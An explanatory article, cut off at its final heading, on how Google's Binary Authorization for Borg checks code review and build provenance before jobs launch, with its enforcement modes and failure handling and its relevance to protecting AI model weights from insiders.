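# Binary Authorization for Borg as a precedent for enforcing reviewed code on AI research clusters

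## What is Binary Authorization for Borg, and what was it built to prevent?

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is an automatic check that Google runs before a program starts on its production machines. BAB compares the program and its settings with a written policy. The usual policy requires that a second person has reviewed the code, that the code is in Google's official repository, and that a locked-down build service has built the program from it. A program that breaks its policy normally does not start. In a document last revised in May 2024, Google says BAB is meant to protect against insider risk, which is the risk that an employee misuses legitimate access or that an outsider misuses an employee's stolen credentials.

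### Borg and the jobs it runs

Borg is Google's cluster manager, the software that chooses a machine for each program and starts it there. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes it running hundreds of thousands of jobs from many thousands of applications, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Ten years later, Borg still ran nearly all Google services, according to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), a paper on the company's move to a second type of processor. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports more than 4 billion container launches a week. That is about 6,600 a second, so any check at launch has to be automatic.

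Engineers submit programs to Borg as jobs, which include the program's container images, arguments and settings. An engineer typically submits a job from the command line, with a configuration file that lists the packages to install, the runtime parameters and any constraints on the choice of machine. A job consists of one or more tasks that all run the same program, and Borg looks for a machine with enough room for each task. Some jobs are services that should never go down, such as the ones behind Gmail and web search. Others are batch computations that take from a few seconds to a few days. Verma and colleagues describe an admission check that immediately rejects a job if its owner requests more processor time or memory than their quota allows. BAB also checks jobs at admission, but it checks where the program came from.

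A container packages a program with the files it depends on. On Borg, it runs as a group of Linux processes that the operating system isolates from other processes on the same machine. Google treats container images as immutable. To change the code of a running service, an engineer builds and deploys a new image instead of logging in and editing the program in place. If every legitimate code change requires a new launch, a check at launch covers them all, which is a large part of why the check is worth having.

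Borg can run a job on almost any compatible machine, so a network address doesn't reliably identify the program behind it. Google therefore gives each job a cryptographic service identity that determines what data the job may read. Borg issues the credentials when it starts the job. The job presents them to each database or service it calls, and that system grants or refuses the request based on the identity's permissions. Several jobs can share one identity. In describing BeyondProd, the wider security model that includes BAB, Google says that trust in a service should depend on the origin of its code, its hardware and its identity, not on its network location.

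### One employee and one program

Suppose a mail service runs under an identity that can read every user's mailbox. An engineer cannot open mailboxes from a personal account but may start jobs under the service's identity because they help keep it running. The engineer writes a short program that copies one user's mail to another location, packs it into a container and submits it to Borg. Borg confirms that the engineer may start jobs under that identity, starts the program and gives it the identity's credentials. The mail store finds the credentials valid and returns the mail, so the program passes every access check.

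The engineer in this example does not need to exploit a software flaw. A production role on Borg is an identity that can run programs in Google's production environment. *How Google protects its production services* (June 2024) explains that members of a role can read, write or delete the data it owns, and can execute code with its authority. Google calls access unilateral if a person can gain it "without any approval from another authorized individual". BAB was built to stop people from gaining unilateral access by running a program.

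People can also reach production systems through administrative access, for example by typing commands on a production machine. Google controls this access separately, through a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe. An employee with unrestricted administrative access would not need to write a program, so BAB does little good unless other controls limit that access.

Google is concerned with accidents as well as malice. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's 2020 book on secure systems, describes two situations. In one, a well-meaning engineer accidentally builds a program from a copy of the code that contains unreviewed changes. In the other, an outside attacker uses an engineer's compromised account to deploy a program with a backdoor. The chapter gives both equal weight because unreviewed code reaches production either way, and a check on the code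 need not establish anyone's motives.

Around 2010, the Google engineer David Barksdale got into the accounts of at least four minors and spied on their call logs and chat transcripts, according to CPO Magazine. The Washington Times (2021), citing an internal Google document leaked to the news site Motherboard, reported that Google had dismissed dozens of employees since 2018 for security-related issues, including 36 in 2020. Most of this was not the offence that BAB addresses. HotHardware's *Leaked Docs Allege Google Fired Dozens Of Employees In 2020* reports that 86% of the allegations concerned the mishandling of confidential internal information, and 10% concerned misuse of systems, which can include reading user data. These figures show that insiders do abuse access, but they don't separate people who ran a program of their own from people who misused a tool they already had, so they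 give little indication of how often the abuse that BAB blocks occurs. The case for BAB rests more on the size of the possible harm, since one program running under the right identity can read every record that the identity can reach.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google's own account of the origin of Binary Authorization for Borg, argues from the size of the organisation rather than from an incident. Within a team, everyone knows and trusts everyone else, but as the organisation grows, so does the chance that somebody in it will try to tamper with code or data. If, hypothetically, one employee in 10,000 would do this, a team of ten has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a company of 100,000 should expect to employ ten. The same reasoning applies to workstations that an outsider might take over.

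### Why Google checks the program as well as the person

Google allows only the employees responsible for running a service, typically its site reliability engineers, to deploy jobs under that service's identity. This limits the risk but can't remove it, because someone has to keep the service running, and permission to launch jobs, by itself, lets a person launch any program. Each of these employees therefore has the same power as the engineer in the mail example. So does an attacker who steals one of their accounts, because the attacker will pass the check on who is launching the job.

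Automation weakens the check on people further. *Deploy only what you trust*, Guo's 2018 post announcing a version of the system for Google's cloud customers, describes companies where deployments happen hundreds of times a day across dozens of teams. These companies rely on human knowledge and trust to control who can deploy, but Guo thinks these cannot keep up. Most of Guo's examples are mundane, such as a developer accidentally deploying a test program to production or somebody in a hurry skipping the tests. The malicious example is a cryptocurrency miner that someone has slipped into the build.

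Spradlin and colleagues conclude that the production environment should verify what someone is deploying as well as who is deploying it. Google called this a move from job identity to code identity when it first described BAB publicly in December 2019. A team that lets the mail service read mailboxes based on job identity is in effect trusting everyone who can launch a job as the mail service, including people who gain that ability later. With code identity, the team trusts specific reviewed code that nobody can change without someone else's approval.

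In the mail example, Borg would now refuse to run the copying program because it wasn't built from reviewed source code. The engineer could still send the program for review, but a colleague would then have to approve a change that copies a user's mail. Disguising the change might work, but it takes more skill and leaves the code and its author's name in the repository.

The program's settings need review too. For example, if a reviewed backup tool takes its destination as an argument, a single person who can change that argument at launch can use the reviewed code to send the backup anywhere. Google's standard policy therefore requires engineers to submit configuration for review in the same way as code, down to individual command-line flags.

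Some of BAB's benefits have little to do with insiders. Google's financial reporting systems must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting that calls for tight control over changes. Staff used to verify compliance partly by hand. Google says BAB automated many of the checks, which let its compliance team cover more services. Google also says BAB made production systems more uniform and so easier to debug.

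### Dates and names

Google's publications imply different start dates for BAB. Guo wrote in 2018 that Google had used the underlying technology to protect its production deployments for "almost a decade", which points to about 2009. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (June 2021) says BAB had been in use "for the past 8+ years", which means mid-2013 at the latest. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that Google had a decade of progress to share when it published SLSA in 2021, which suggests about 2011.

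These statements conflict less than they seem to. "8+ years" is only a minimum, so it allows for an earlier start. Guo was introducing a commercial product and referred to "internal Google technology" without naming BAB, so the longer figure may include earlier systems. Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe BAB as developing through a series of smaller improvements, each building on the one before, which leaves no obvious single start date. The safest reading is that BAB was in use by mid-2013 and that some form of the technology probably goes back to around 2009.

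Google released a trial version of the cloud product in 2018 and published its first paper on the internal system in December 2019. In June 2021 it released Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open standard that makes BAB's main ideas available to other organisations. BAB was by then mandatory for all of Google's production workloads, according to the SLSA announcement. Google soon gave the standard to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

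Over the same years, Google began to present the check as more than a defence against insiders. The SLSA announcement opens with attacks from outside, including one in which attackers broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and added malicious behaviour to each build. Lees and Chuvakin trace BAB to the limits of perimeter security, the practice of defending a network at its edge. That explanation fits well enough with the one about insiders, since an employee and an attacker with an employee's account are both already inside the network.

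The names can be confusing. Google also calls BAB "Binary and Configuration ID" (BCID) internally. "Binary Authorization" without "for Borg" is the name of the cloud product that customers run on their own clusters, but Lees and Chuvakin also use it for the internal system. "For Borg" is no longer exact, because Google has extended BAB to some other environments.

### Why AI developers care

For AI developers, the asset that resembles the mailboxes in the example is model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The programs that train, test and serve a model all need to read its weights. Someone who wants to steal the weights from inside the cluster will usually need a program too, as will an insider who wants to overwrite some of them to make the model misbehave, a possibility that Chaudhuri and colleagues raise. Restricting which programs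 may run under an identity that can read the weights therefore controls access to the weights, provided that the administrative and physical routes are also closed. Employee access is a current concern at these companies. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported in October that an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI had led researchers to call for tighter controls on employee access, though no check on software would stop a hidden microphone. Stolen accounts and other outside attacks matter at least as much. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from early December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND for the protection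 of model weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

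## How does Google check where a program came from before it runs?

It is hard to tell from a finished program whether anyone reviewed its source code. BAB therefore relies on signed records from earlier steps, so Google has to control those steps too. Google describes four mandatory ones: code review, a verifiable build, deployment in a container and a service identity.

An invented job called mail-search shows how they work together. It reads users' mailboxes to build a search index and runs under a service identity of the same name. An engineer wants it to also index the names of attachments.

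### From an edit to a container image

The engineer changes the code in a private working copy and sends the change for review. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the owners of mail-search must agree to it. The engineer then submits the change to the central repository, which holds most of Google's source code. This lets Google enforce review in one place instead of relying on each team to set up its own rule. Google checks code from outside the company less strictly. When it imports a change to an open-source library, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but there is often no equivalent review of every edit by the library's developers.

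The next step is the build, which turns source code into a program a machine can run. To keep unreviewed changes out, Google's engineers request the build from a central service, which runs it in an isolated environment they don't control. Spradlin and colleagues think it is usually fine for someone to start a build if they can't meaningfully influence how it runs. The service fetches the submitted code, builds the program and signs a provenance record of what it did.

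A build is verifiable if its provenance is trustworthy. One way to achieve that is to use a trusted build service. Another is for whoever checks the program to repeat the build and compare the two results bit by bit. Open-source projects such as Debian have independent parties do this in advance and publish their results. Google could not repeat the build at every launch, because builds often take minutes or hours and it often has to decide within milliseconds whether to start a job. Repeating a build also works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which isn't always practical to ensure. With a trusted service, Google needs to build each program only once, but an attacker who took over the service could produce a valid provenance record for any program.

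Finally, the program goes into a container image. Spradlin and colleagues treat packaging as another build, with the program as its input and the image as its output. The record for this step can identify the program by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The hash links the image to the program, and the program's record links back to the source code. Google keeps that source code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the repository, so investigators can read what went into a suspicious program.

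### How the job gets its identity

A member of the mail-search team now submits the job to Borg Prime, Borg's central controller, which older documents call the Borgmaster. Borg Prime confirms that this person may run jobs as mail-search. It also calls BAB, which checks the job against the policy for that identity. If the job meets the policy, Borg Prime gives it a certificate for Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), the system that Google's services use to identify each other and encrypt their traffic.

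According to Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), the controller creates the certificate and a private key, which the job uses to prove that the certificate is its own. The controller sends both over an encrypted channel to Borg's agent on the machine that will run the job, and replaces them about every two days while the job runs. Google says that only machines that have passed a check of their startup software can host jobs with these credentials.

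When mail-search asks the mail store for a mailbox, each side presents its certificate. The mail store follows the signatures on the job's certificate back to a central signing service, whose public key is on every Google machine. It also checks a list of revoked certificates and a document that specifies who may issue certificates for which identities. In Google's example of the issuer check, an employee named Mallory gets the signing service to sign a certificate for a powerful network administrator's identity. The certificate names Mallory as its issuer, so any service Mallory contacts will reject it. In the same way, an engineer can't get around Borg Prime by making their own certificate for mail-search.

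Once these checks have identified the calling service, the mail store can check whether its owner has listed that service as a permitted caller. Engineers can try out code before review by running it under a separate development identity, which the owners of production services configure those services not to trust.

Borg Prime issues the certificate only after BAB has approved the job. A program that avoids BAB may still run, but it can't prove that it is mail-search, so the mail store will refuse its requests to read mailboxes. If BAB could stop Borg from starting a job but had no connection to certificates, someone who found another way to start a program on a production machine might also find a way to give it the mail-search identity.

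This arrangement also saves a great deal of work, because BAB checks a caller's build history only once, when the job starts. By 2017, Google's services were making on the order of ten billion calls to each other every second, too many to repeat that check for each call. As Google explains in its account of BeyondProd, a valid and unrevoked certificate implies that the caller runs on a trusted machine and has passed BAB's checks. The team that runs the mail store therefore doesn't have to write code to inspect provenance.

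A job that passed a permissive policy, or that started under an exception, gets a certificate that works just as well as one issued under a strict policy. For this reason, Google lets the owners of a data service require callers to meet particular BAB requirements. A person with command-line access to a running job could also copy its credentials. Google acknowledges this danger and has removed such access for most of its staff.

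### Why every request has to pass the same point

Spradlin and colleagues use the term "choke point" for a place that all deployment requests must pass through. An attacker can bypass a check placed anywhere else. For example, if the machines in a cluster accepted jobs from anyone who could reach them over the network, an attacker could send a job straight to a machine and avoid the policy check.

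They give an example from Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager that Borg inspired. One control node normally hands out work to the other machines. To make it a choke point, an administrator configures the other machines to accept work only from that node. The organisation can also put the check in a separate program in front of the control node, but then the control node must accept requests only through that program.

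Borg Prime is a particularly good place for the check because it both starts jobs and issues their credentials. Google had already done much of the preparation by using immutable images, which mean that new code arrives through Borg Prime when a job starts. A company whose staff still log in to servers to update programs would have to end that practice before a check at launch could achieve much.

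Some software can't go through Borg's check on jobs, because a machine needs an operating system and Borg's own agent before it can accept any job. These have to be installed another way, which needs its own enforcement. At Google, each machine verifies digital signatures on its startup software and the core of its operating system. Without Borg Prime's restriction on machines, an attacker could leave every job unchanged, tamper with the operating system underneath and take the credentials from there.

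### What a provenance record contains

Google describes each record as a signed certificate that covers a build's sources and dependencies, the hashes of the resulting files and the full build parameters. Spradlin and colleagues recommend a longer list of fields, of which only the signature and the outputs are strictly required. The table applies their list to mail-search, and all its values and rules are invented.

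| Field | Record for the mail-search image | Rule in the mail-search policy |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Signature made with the build service's key | The signature must match that key |
| Outputs | Image with hash 9f2c…41 | The hash must equal that of the submitted image |
| Sources | Central repository, folder mail/search, revision 48213 | Must be a submitted revision from this folder of this repository |
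| Dependencies | Compiler and 36 libraries, each with its hash | No rule, because the reviewed source files specify them |
| Command | Build the target "indexer" with no extra options | Must be exactly this command |
| Environment | Processor type | No rule |
| Input metadata | Revision submitted on 2 November | Must be less than 90 days old |
| Debugging information | Name of the build machine | No rule |
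| Versioning | Build time and format version | The format must be a current one |

The source entry needs both a name and a version. The policy engine, the program that compares records with policies, uses the name to confirm that the code came from the right repository. Investigators use the version to find the exact source code. The build time and format version help an organisation withdraw old records, for example after it discovers a flaw in how the build service used to work.

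Under the open standard SLSA, the record must include everything that the person who requested the build could choose, and whoever checks the program must verify those choices. They deserve more suspicion than the build service's own settings, which need no verification because anyone who accepts the record already trusts the service.

The dependency field can be incomplete, because even at build level 3 SLSA requires only a best effort to list every dependency. Checking the dependencies of dependencies also soon becomes impractical, since a compiler is itself built with an earlier compiler, and organisations that follow the chain have to stop at some point.

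A policy can also check that the code has been tested (Google, 2019). Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring a recent security scan, which would stop an engineer from launching an old version with a known weakness. Google treats the policy as code, so changing it requires a review. Otherwise an engineer could add an unapproved repository to the policy and build from it.

### Three checks and four ways to fail them

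A policy engine has to establish three things:

- The record is authentic. The engine verifies the signature with the build service's public key, which also shows that nobody has altered the record since.
- The record belongs to this program. The engine computes the hash of the submitted image and compares it with the hash in the record.
- The contents of the record satisfy the policy. The engine compares the source, the command and the other fields with the rules.

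All three checks are necessary. Without the signature check, anyone could write a favourable record. Without the hash check, an attacker could attach a genuine record for a good program to a bad one. Without the policy check, the engine would accept anything the build service had ever built, including unreviewed experiments. SLSA's guide to verification, *Build*, recommends the same checks in the same order.

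Suppose an engineer builds mail-search on a laptop and submits the image. BAB rejects it because it has no provenance. If the engineer writes a provenance record and signs it with a personal key, the signature check fails. If the engineer instead copies the record from last week's official build, the signature is valid, but the hash check fails because the laptop's image differs from the official one. Only an image that matched the official one byte for byte would pass, and it would be harmless because it would be the same program.

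Now suppose the engineer copies the code to another repository, adds a few lines that forward mail and asks the official service to build it. The service builds it and signs a record of the build. The signature and the hash are both correct, but the policy check fails because the record lists a repository that the mail-search policy doesn't allow. The check works here because the build service accurately recorded which repository the code came from.

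Changed flags are harder, because a program can receive flags at two times. Some apply during the build. GCC, a common compiler, has an option that replaces chosen names in the source code with other text, so an engineer could use it to change what reviewed code does without editing the code. If the engineer requests a build with this option, the program passes the signature and hash checks but fails the policy check, because the build command contains something extra. The policy check catches this only if the policy covers the command. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any parameter they don't recognise. It also recommends keeping compiler options in the repository next to the code, so that checking the source also checks the options.

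Other flags apply at launch. Suppose mail-search has a flag that sets where it writes the index, and the engineer changes it to a personal folder. The image is still the one reviewers approved, so its record passes all three checks. BAB can catch the change only by checking the job's configuration as well.

Google doesn't explain how BAB verifies that the configuration went through review. In its wider paper on production security, Google says that the build system produces most production job configurations, as well as programs, verifiably from reviewed code. So the configuration probably has its own provenance record, and BAB can apply the same three checks to it. An edited copy would fail the hash check, and a configuration that the engineer had officially processed but never submitted would fail the policy check.

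Configuration is hard to verify because engineers often use a tool on their own workstations to generate the final settings from a reviewed file. The server receives only the result, so it can't check whether the settings match the file. SLSA recommends that the server read the configuration directly from the repository instead. Spradlin and colleagues add that habit is also a problem, because engineers who would never build a production program from a locally edited copy of the code may readily launch one with a locally edited configuration.

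### One signing key and many policies

An organisation could sign approved programs instead of keeping provenance records. The build service would hold a separate key for each service and use the mail-search key only for programs built from the mail-search code. Borg would then only need to check that the image was signed with the right key.

It is hard to confirm that the build service always chooses the right key. With 1,000 services, it would hold 1,000 keys and instructions matching each one to a source. An auditor who wanted to know which code could run as mail-search would have to study those instructions and every way of changing them. If a mistake let people build from any repository and still get the mail-search signature, the signature would look the same as always, and Borg would accept the program.

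With provenance, the build service uses a single key and records where the code came from, but doesn't decide where a program may run. The mail-search policy lists the permitted source, so the auditor can find it in one place. If the same mistake let people build from any repository, the record for a program built from the wrong one would name that repository, and the policy check would fail.

Because the record of a program's origin is separate from the decision to run it, Google can apply different rules to the same program without building or signing it again. It attaches each policy to a service identity, so a program can face strict rules where it reads users' mail and looser rules in a test environment. The records already contain the facts that the rules refer to, so owners can also tighten a policy and test existing programs against it.

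### Keeping the key away from the build

A single key makes the policies simpler, but anyone who steals it can forge a record for any program at the company. The key is hard to protect in the build service because teams need to define their own build steps, which can be arbitrary programs. Spradlin and colleagues describe this as remote code execution by design. A malicious step that ran next to the key could steal it, write false information into the record, alter the machine to affect later builds, or interfere with another build in progress. Banning custom steps wouldn't remove the danger, because compilers are complicated enough to contain exploitable flaws.

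The solution is to split the build between a trusted program, called the orchestrator, and the team's own commands. The orchestrator prepares a clean environment, either a sandbox on the same machine or a separate machine, and starts the build there. The team's commands run inside that environment without special privileges or access to the signing key. When they finish, the orchestrator takes the output, creates the record and signs it. A malicious build step can still produce a malicious program, but it can't change what the record lists as the source, so reviewers and investigators know where to look.

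The orchestrator should also fetch everything the build needs. If a build step downloads a library by itself over an unprotected connection, an attacker can replace the library in transit, and the replacement may never appear in the record. In a hermetic build, the team declares all inputs in advance and only the orchestrator retrieves them. The declaration includes the compiler and is part of the source code, so anyone who wants to swap in a backdoored compiler has to get that change through review.

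These measures protect the key from the people who use the build service, but not from the people who run it. SLSA's build level 3 explicitly does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform. Google's response is partly organisational, with strict automated requirements and additional manual controls on the systems that enforce BAB. Google doesn't describe either further.

A newer design, *Kettle* (2026), uses hardware to protect the signing key. Each build runs in a fresh virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and the orchestrator runs in a different one. The processor's security hardware holds the key outside the build's virtual machine and signs a report that contains the hash of the provenance record. Software in the build can't read the key, even if it takes complete control of its virtual machine. This shifts some trust from the operators of the build service to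 the maker of the processor.

### How an empty file slowed the system down

Google's first method of storing provenance caused problems unrelated to attackers. The build service uploaded each program's provenance record to a database, separately from the program itself. When someone launched a job, the policy engine computed the hash of each file and looked up the matching record. Spradlin and colleagues report that this mostly worked.

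Problems arose because one hash could have many records. Each build adds a record, and builds that produce identical files produce identical hashes. The extreme case was the empty file. Many builds include one in their output, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database held "literally millions" of records for that hash. To verify an empty file, the policy engine had to search for any record that met the policy.

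The time this took grew in proportion to the number of records. Google wanted an answer within 100 milliseconds and missed that target by several orders of magnitude. For example, an engine that needed a tenth of a millisecond per record would take about 50 seconds for half a million records, or 500 times the target.

The error messages also became less useful. With one record, BAB could report that the source was X when the policy required Y, and the engineer would know what to fix. With many records, it could report only that none had passed, as in Spradlin and colleagues' example, "None of these 497,129 records met the policy."

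Uploads could also fail without anyone noticing. BAB would then refuse to run a legitimate program because its record was missing, and the engineer would have no idea why. Google could have made each build wait until its upload succeeded, but then builds would have failed whenever the database did.

Spradlin and colleagues now recommend avoiding a database where possible and sending the record along with the program. The engine then has one record to check and one result to explain for each image. On Kubernetes, for example, an engineer can attach the record to the launch request as an annotation. In Google's more recent description of BeyondProd, the build system produces a package with a signed certificate and BAB validates that certificate at deployment, which fits this advice.

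Spradlin and colleagues recommend that exactly one policy apply to each job, because if two do, engineers have to know whether the job must satisfy both or only one. An organisation that wants a company-wide rule can check that every policy includes it. Google also replaced an early policy language that allowed very flexible rules with a much more limited one, because it couldn't generate useful error messages from the flexible rules.

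## When does the check block a job, and when does it only record a problem?

When a job violates its BAB policy, Borg can either refuse the job or start it while BAB records the problem, depending on how the response to violations is set. The policy's strictness is a separate setting, so a job can meet its policy and still contain code that nobody has reviewed.

The terms "auditable code" and "audit-only" are easy to confuse. "Auditable code" is a level of strictness at which a policy accepts any program that investigators can trace to stored source code, whether or not that code was reviewed. "Audit-only" is a response in which BAB checks a job against its policy, whatever the policy requires, and records violations without blocking the job.

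Suppose an engineer has the official build service build unreviewed code and then launches it. If the policy requires only auditable code, the job starts and nobody gets an alert, because the job complies. If the policy requires submitted code but is audit-only, the job still starts, but BAB reports the violation.

### Four levels of strictness

Chen (陈, 2021) numbers the levels from 0 to 3 in *零信任实践分享*, an article on applying zero-trust security. Chen worked on the security of Google's production environment from 2015 to 2020.

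- Level 0 is no check at all.
- Level 1 requires auditable code, built from known sources by a secure build service.
- Level 2 requires submitted code. The program must come from a particular place in the repository, such as Gmail's own code, and the code must have passed review and tests.
- Level 3 adds the configuration, which must go through the same process as the code.

According to Chen, in February 2020 level 2 was the default for all Google services and level 3 was the default for the most closely protected ones. The May 2024 document lists all three requirements (auditable code, submitted code and submitted configuration) as the default for every service on Borg. If both accounts are right, Google tightened its general default in those four years to cover configuration as well as code.

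Google requires BAB protection for any identity that can access user data or other sensitive information, but a service without such access may require only auditable code or turn BAB off. A sensitive service can do either only with an approved exception, and Google says these exceptions are rare. Chen adds that a service may also be at level 0 because it already has protection equivalent to BAB.

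Because policy changes need a review, one engineer can't quietly move mail-search from level 3 to level 0 before launching a program.

Turning BAB off also affects where a job can run. Google says some workloads "must always run without BAB", because the check can slow down early development and experiments on data that isn't sensitive. Google confines these jobs to development machines unless they run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the machine. On other machines, an unchecked program outside a sandbox might exploit a flaw in the operating system, take over the machine and attack a sensitive job running there. Some better-protected jobs share the development machines, and Google accepts a remaining risk to them.

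### Blocking at launch and checking again later

Google's 2024 document describes two modes. The first is deploy-time enforcement, in which Borg does not start a job that breaks its policy. Services can opt out in rare cases, with a justification.

The second mode is continuous verification, which applies to every job while it runs, however BAB treated it at launch. At least once a day, a BAB process checks jobs that have started against the current versions of their policies. If a job doesn't comply, BAB notifies the service's owners so they can deal with it. Google doesn't describe an automatic shutdown here. Notifying the owners instead is reasonable for a service like mail-search, where an automatic shutdown could let a mistake in a new policy take down every running copy at once.

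The paper that Google released in December 2019 seems to have named a third mode. Long's summary of Google's approach, *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google* (2021), written for a company that sells compliance software, lists deploy-time audit, deploy-time enforcement and continuous verification. It defines deploy-time audit as auditing the policy at deployment without enforcing it. Chen also describes a blocking mode and an alert mode, which records violations and notifies the people concerned.

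The 2024 document no longer lists audit as a mode, but a service that opts out of enforcement still gets continuous verification. Its jobs run and its owners hear about violations, which is much the same as audit-only operation. Google seems to have used audit-only operation mainly as a stage in introducing the rule.

Continuous verification does not stop any jobs on its own, so it has to work alongside enforcement. Long presents the three modes as steps of increasing security, with continuous verification at the top, which could mislead a team into thinking that it no longer needs enforcement. Google's December 2019 announcement already described both.

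### What each combination prevents

The table applies the levels to three launches an engineer might try under the mail-search identity. The first is a program built on a laptop, so it has no provenance. The second is unreviewed code that the official service built. The third is the reviewed program with changed settings, for example to send the index to a personal folder.

| Policy requires | Response | Prevents | Detects only after launch | Runs without any alert |
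|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nothing | Nothing | All three |
| Auditable code | Block | Laptop program | Jobs that got around the launch check, within about a day | Unreviewed code, changed settings |
| Auditable code | Record | Nothing | Laptop program, within about a day | Unreviewed code, changed settings |
| Submitted code | Block | Laptop program, unreviewed code | Jobs that got around the launch check, within about a day | Changed settings |
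| Submitted code | Record | Nothing | Laptop program, unreviewed code, within about a day | Changed settings |
| Submitted code and configuration | Block | All three | Jobs that got around the launch check, within about a day | None of the three |
| Submitted code and configuration | Record | Nothing | All three, within about a day | None of the three |

The limit of about a day comes from the daily recheck. An audit-only check that sends its alert at launch could warn the owners within minutes, but somebody still has to read the alert, understand it and stop the job.

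That is often too slow to prevent a theft. If the daily check runs at noon and an engineer launches a program at 1 p.m. that copies mail for an hour, the check finds the violation 22 hours after the copying has finished. A one-hour job that starts at a random time has about a 4% chance of being active during a daily check, and an engineer who knows the schedule can avoid the check entirely. Checking every hour would shorten the delay, but it would not recover mail that had already been copied.

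Detection works much better against accidents. If someone launches mail-search from a working copy with a few unreviewed changes, the job may run for weeks, and an alert on the second day lets the team replace it before the changes do much harm. An audit-only check gives reasonable protection when damage builds up slowly or can be undone, but little protection when one short job can do all the damage, such as by stealing mail or model weights.

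Google found the limits of detection when it monitored remote logins over SSH, another route into its machines. It logged the commands people typed and searched them for signs of malicious behaviour, but it calls such detection "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". It later removed most of this SSH access. BAB's reports are just as reactive, although they should be harder to evade because BAB compares a job with a fixed rule and doesn't have to recognise malicious behaviour.

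It also matters who receives the alert. The engineers who can launch jobs as mail-search usually maintain it, so an alert to the service's owners may go to the culprit's own team, or even to the culprit. According to Google's white paper on privileged access (2020), a central security team also monitors exceptions in the company's "deployment integrity logs" so that unreviewed or unsubmitted code doesn't run in privileged environments, whether by accident or through an attack.

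### What investigators can recover

After the mail is stolen, investigators can still use the records to find out what happened. In the one-hour theft, the logged launch request should identify the account that submitted the job and the image that the job ran. If the official service built that image, its provenance record identifies the source code, which shows whose mail the program copied and where it sent the mail. Spradlin and colleagues say that working this out from the finished program alone would take too much effort to be practical.

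Google's 18-month minimum for keeping sources matters most for code that nobody submitted. Submitted code stays in the repository's history anyway, but an engineer could delete a private working copy within minutes of launching a program built from it. If a theft were discovered two years later, investigators might no longer find the unsubmitted code.

Retention is also a reason to enforce a level 1 policy, even though that policy lets unreviewed code run. Under an audit-only policy, the engineer could run a program built on a laptop. The logs would still identify an account and an image, but Google would have no source code to read. If Borg blocks programs without provenance, anyone who wants to run a malicious program has to leave a copy of its source with Google first.

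Recording a problem without blocking the job may deter an employee who expects to be identified. It will do less to deter an outsider using a stolen account, since the job will be logged under the employee's name.

### Why blocking at launch isn't enough

Even if Borg refused every bad job at launch, a daily recheck would still be useful, because the launch check applies that day's policy and policies change. Suppose the mail-search team learns in March that an old version of its code has a serious flaw, and changes the policy to require a newer revision. Borg will refuse the old version from then on, but copies that started in February will keep running until someone replaces them, and the recheck finds those copies. Spradlin and colleagues consider the recheck particularly important when an organisation first turns on a policy, because none of the jobs already running has had to meet it.

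Other jobs start without meeting the policy. An operator may have used an emergency override, or the service that makes the decision may have been down when the request arrived. The policy may also have been in a trial run, which lets every job start and reports the ones it would have blocked. Google's cloud product offers trial runs and logs the violations. Google says the product's continuous validation also regularly logs running workloads that started during a trial run or through an override, along with those that break an updated policy.

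Teams can also use the recheck to test a policy change before making it. If the mail-search team wants to move from level 2 to level 3, it can check its running jobs against the stricter rules and see which would fail. Otherwise, the team might not learn that a job fails the new rules until Borg refuses to restart part of the service.

All of this depends on what BAB recorded at launch. Spradlin and colleagues say that the enforcement point usually has to log the full request, and that even this may not be enough. On Borg, a request to run a job refers to packages, which hold the program, and to "allocs", which are blocks of machine resources reserved in advance, but it doesn't include their details. Google therefore had to join its logs for jobs, allocs and packages to reconstruct everything needed for one decision.

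The logs also have to record how things stood when each job launched. Suppose a job asks for "the latest mail-search package" on Monday and the team releases a new package on Tuesday. A checker that looked up the latest package on Wednesday would examine the wrong program and might approve a job that had broken the rules.

### What happens when BAB is down

Sometimes BAB can't give Borg an answer, or takes very long to give one, as with the empty file. Borg then has to either start the job unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

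Failing open keeps services available but removes the protection. While BAB is down, enforcement is audit-only at best, because Google can only check the jobs afterwards. An engineer who wanted to run a forbidden program could wait for an outage, or try to cause one by flooding BAB with requests. Spradlin and colleagues still say that failing open is often necessary, especially when an organisation first introduces enforcement and the new check is most likely to contain mistakes.

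Failing closed keeps the protection but can turn a fault in BAB into an outage elsewhere. Jobs that are already running could continue, but teams couldn't launch new ones, and Google usually starts about 4 million containers every ten minutes. Teams also couldn't release repairs, which might include a fix for the system that caused the fault. Chen notes that BAB also protects Google's build service, so if BAB failed closed, it could block a corrected version of that service.

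The same worry can affect how a company builds its check. When engineers at Block, a payments company, wanted to verify programs entering its Kubernetes clusters, they extended an admission check they already ran instead of installing a second one, partly because another component in the path of every launch would have added new ways to fail.

By 2024 Google seems to have chosen to fail closed, at least for services under enforcement. Its document says that the emergency procedure also serves as a backup for a failure of BAB "that would otherwise block a deployment", which implies that such failures do block deployments. During an outage, someone who needs to launch a job must override the check for that job and give a reason. Failing open would let in every job that arrived during the outage without requiring a reason.

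## How are emergencies and exceptions handled?

Google lets engineers override BAB in an emergency. Each override covers one launch and alerts two teams. Google also lets some services run permanently under weaker rules. These exceptions can cover every launch under an identity, often without alerting anyone.

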